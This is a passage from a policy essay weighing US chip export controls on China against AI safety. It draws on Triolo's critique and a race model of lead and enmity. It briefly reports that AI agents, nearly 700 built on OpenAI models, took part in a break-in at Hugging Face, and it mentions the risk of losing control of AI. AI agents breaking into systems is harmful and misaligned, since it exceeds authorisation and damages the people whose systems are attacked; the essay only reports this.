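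Defenders also point out that governments can count chips more easily than ideas, so sales records could help to enforce a future safety agreement.

Many supporters of the controls defend them for reasons other than safety. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller, a Tufts University professor who wrote the book *Chip War*, defends them as a source of American power. He thinks the 2022 decision "now looks prescient" because privileged access to chips is one important reason American companies lead the industry. If he is right, the controls gave the United States the lead that the safety argument requires, but his argument does not depend on anyone using that lead to be cautious.

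### Triolo's case against the controls

The fullest critique that names CSET is Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group who specializes in China and technology policy. The consultancy advises companies on foreign markets, so some of its clients may have an interest in looser controls.

Triolo calls CSET "an early driver" of the focus on China and of the idea that chokepoints could slow China down, and he identifies Open Philanthropy as a major donor. In his account, people who worried about AI initially wanted to restrict compute so that nobody could misuse it. Between 2021 and 2022, he says, they narrowed their attention to China, and the policy became a contest over who would reach AGI first.

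He thinks this contest could lead to war. If both governments believe that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, each has a strong reason to stop the other from building it first, and neither can tell how close the other is. One of them might attack the other's data centers. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips, if it thought American companies were about to build AGI with them.

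Beijing could have this fear even if it could buy every chip Nvidia makes, so the danger over Taiwan comes mainly from the belief that winning the AI race would bring a decisive advantage. But the controls probably increase that danger, because China has less to lose from a shutdown of Taiwan's chip factories if it can't buy their best chips.

Triolo also argues that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry, and that they block any worldwide safety regime, which would need Chinese companies and the Chinese government. He points out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. In a 2024 essay, however, Amodei called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" with AI.

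Some of Triolo's claims go too far. He writes that the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection to the military, but the Pentagon has identified Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as having such ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Alibaba denies it. Triolo also writes that nobody tried to bring together a wider group of experts before applying the policy to China. The Treasury and the Commerce Department had raised several of his objections inside the government before October 2022, but they lost the argument.

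His remedies are more moderate than his diagnosis. He wants the two governments to talk regularly about AGI. He also wants looser controls on some hardware, such as chips for running finished models, to build confidence. He would admit Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and revive the international safety meetings that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. His boldest proposal is that all companies eventually publish their models' parameters.

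### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the leader's caution in an AI race depends on both the size of its lead and the hostility between teams. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

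Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. So the follower stays behind as long as

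*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or full safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With an illustrative lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, for a payoff of 0.2, and it gets the same payoff by staying behind. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. The table shows what happens if controls raise the lead to 0.3, which is also an illustrative number.

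| Effect of the controls | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Longer lead, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Longer lead, enmity doubled | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Unless the leader is already fully safe, controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity. Miller's evidence is mostly about *D* and Triolo's argument is mostly about *e*, so both can be right about those terms. The model also counts against Triolo's proposal to publish all AI models, since that would eliminate almost all of every lead.

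In this calculation, *e* is the follower's enmity, although Armstrong and colleagues assume for simplicity that it is the same for every team. For the chip controls, the important question is therefore how bad China thinks an American victory would be. Angry statements about trade are only indirect evidence of that. China might resent losing Nvidia's chips and still not expect much harm from American AI. But it might also conclude that a country willing to cut off its chip supply would do worse with a decisive advantage.

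Armstrong and colleagues also found, awkwardly for CSET, that danger rises when teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, because a team that knows its rival is just ahead can count on winning with a small cut in safety. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of about 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities, and zero if neither team knows either one.

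CSET's work was to tell Washington how strong China was. In 2019, many officials there already believed inflated figures. A country that is ahead but thinks its rival is closer than it is will cut back on safety needlessly, and CSET's lower estimates of Chinese spending could have helped prevent that.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission concerns American companies. When there are more than two teams, *D* is the gap between the first and the second. If both are American, slowing a Chinese company in third place does not change the leader's safety.

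China could still matter if American companies feared each other's success much less than China feared theirs. If the same reasoning is applied to each rival in turn, the leader could be fully safe against an American rival 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.1. A Chinese rival 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5 would allow a safety level of only 0.4, so the Chinese company would determine the leader's safety level even from third place. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out.

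Their model also doesn't include the passage of time. Controls might lengthen the lead for five years and shorten it afterward, if they help China build a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. It makes no difference in the model whether the lead grows because the leader speeds up or because the follower slows down, though the first leaves less time for safety research.

The losing team in these calculations also cannot start a war, which is Triolo's worst fear. The teams do not negotiate, although agreements could move them to a safer outcome, according to the paper. Monitoring chips would be most useful for such an agreement.

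### How the controls changed after 2022

Washington has revised the controls almost every year, and not always in the same direction.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New performance limits brought more AI chips under control | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Many more Chinese companies joined the Entity List, and more chipmaking tools came under control | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Framework set limits on chip exports worldwide; Trump's officials declined to enforce it | Tighter on paper |
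| April 2025 | A ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits; the administration reversed it that summer | Tighter, then looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 and similar chips, which officials had previously presumed they would refuse | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses for large-scale remote use of chips in foreign data centers, and for chip exports to five more countries | Tighter |

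The H200 decision led to far fewer chip deliveries than the approvals allowed. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200-class chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, WFTV reported. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the department, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China.

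The November rule closed a gap that Chinese companies had used for years. They could not import the best chips but could rent them in places such as Malaysia. A foreign data center now needs a license to give a Chinese-owned company access to compute above a threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is roughly the compute of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters must also keep records of how a data center checks who owns its customers.

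This is the closest the controls have come to the monitoring Khan proposed in 2021. But the records show who owns a customer, not whether it builds AI safely, and the rule does not apply to American developers.

Some analysts pointed out before the rule that renting out chips gave the United States some leverage, because Washington could threaten to switch them off. CSET's researchers had made the same argument for selling chips to Chinese civilians. By closing the gap, the administration chose a longer American lead rather than China's continued dependence.

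Trump may yet move the other way. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he told Fox News that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would restore the moving limit that Sullivan gave up in 2022.

### Did the lead grow?

Chinese companies supply some of the best evidence that the controls hurt them. In The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, Tencent's Martin Lau says of the turn to Chinese chips, "It sets everyone back in China." Moonshot, a leading developer, warned that losing foreign compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Another developer, Z.ai, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. But Z.ai had planned to release that model in November, and the rule took effect only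 on November 19, so the rule can hardly explain the whole delay.

Before then, the controls had large gaps. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has argued for tighter controls, estimated that 24 percent of China's AI compute came from chips rented abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Smuggling is hard to measure, and Miller puts the rented share at about a fifth. If the estimates are roughly right, nearly half of China's AI compute came through channels that Washington had failed to close.

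The best-known smuggling allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Its accusers say it also shipped advanced chips into China, and American officials were investigating. Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had delayed action against the company for months, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

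These leaks complicate the popular argument that good Chinese models prove the controls useless. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Blackwell chips, which they could not legally import. The claim remains unproven. If he is right, the companies got around the controls, and their models are little evidence of how well they would do without American chips.

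It is hard to say how far Chinese models trail, because the gap depends on the test used and changes from month to month. It seems to have narrowed between 2023, when Toner and her co-authors estimated it at two or three years, and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It might have narrowed more without the controls.

Since then, both sides have described a persistent gap. Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 controls, said in the autumn of 2026 that America was still ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A Chinese industry analyst told Global Times, a state newspaper that usually stresses China's progress, that the gap "could persist for quite some time" (*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

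The controls account for only part of *D*. American companies were already ahead before 2022, and they had better chip designers and much more private investment.

How long the lead lasts will depend on China's own chip industry. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia hardware in 2027, but was considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. Triolo predicted this response, which would give Huawei and its competitors the customers that Matheny and Flynn had warned a chip ban would create. But Beijing had been subsidizing chips since long before 2022, so the controls can explain only the extra effort.

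For now, Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, but that figure includes older kinds of chips, so it is a poor measure of AI chip production. The analyst in Global Times named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck, as CSET's researchers had expected. The equipment controls, which owe more to CSET than the chip ban does, therefore seem to be a large part of why Chinese AI chips remain scarce.

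Triolo predicted in 2025 that both countries had enough compute for at least two more generations of models. The shortages Chinese companies reported in late 2026 suggest he underestimated how much the controls could hurt.

### Did the hostility grow?

China's clearest retaliation for the chip controls came in December 2024. After the Biden administration expanded the controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into chips and weapons. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

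China's limits on rare earths were mainly part of the trade war, though Triolo includes them in China's retaliation for the chip controls. Beijing imposed the first of these limits in April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Events in November 2026 show that retaliation is a poor measure of hostility. The day after Washington announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips, China's Commerce Ministry said the US had "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). That same week, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for a foreign leader. A few days later, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban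 until January 27, 2027.

Beijing may have been calm because it thought Trump would protect it from something worse. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that "Trump is Xi's best option". A country can stay polite for tactical reasons and still dread its rival's victory, so the summit is weak evidence that *e* is low.

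Talks about AI resumed while the controls were in force. Little cooperation had followed Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. In September the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China published its own account of the agreement, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes. Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

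After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent added that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips.

The dialogue counts against Triolo's claim that American policy would "preclude" progress on safety. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere, and the two governments seem to have kept the subjects apart. The controls still don't deserve credit for the talks, because the governments had more obvious reasons to talk, including a new Anthropic model skilled at hacking and the AI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July.

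The talks are also modest. Triolo himself told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. McGuire thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China's belief that it can catch up makes cooperation harder. By that reasoning, a longer US lead might make Beijing more willing to bargain, though it could also make it more desperate.

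A hotline could prevent a war that starts by mistake, which was one of Danzig's main concerns. That danger is separate from the one in the model, and a hotline would not make China less afraid of an American victory.

The answer depends heavily on whether China is trying to reach AGI first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see three dangers in an American push to win: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. If they are right, America does not yet face the determined follower that the model assumes. A longer lead would then add less safety than the table suggests, and the controls might provoke China into a race it had not joined. If Hannas and his colleagues are right that China is pursuing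 AGI by other routes, the lead matters more. But chip limits may do less to protect that lead if those routes need less compute.

### Caution or speed?

In the model, a longer lead automatically makes the leader safer, because it gains nothing from taking more risk than it needs to stay first. Real companies can also use the extra time to earn more money or build a more powerful system. Miller writes that over four years the world's big technology companies spent billions of dollars on American-designed chips and the data centers to hold them. He offers this as evidence that the controls succeeded, but it is also evidence that the companies were moving quickly.

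American politicians have not treated the lead as a chance to slow down either. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to remove regulations that stand in the way. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who in August 2026 called for actions to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". People who defend the controls on safety grounds want to slow rivals but not to speed up American innovation.

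OpenAI showed some caution when it paused part of its training after nearly 700 agents built with its models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The American lead over China may have made that decision easier, since a company that expected a Chinese rival to overtake it within weeks would have found it harder to stop. But OpenAI paused because something had already gone wrong, and its closest competitors were American companies, which the chip controls don't slow.
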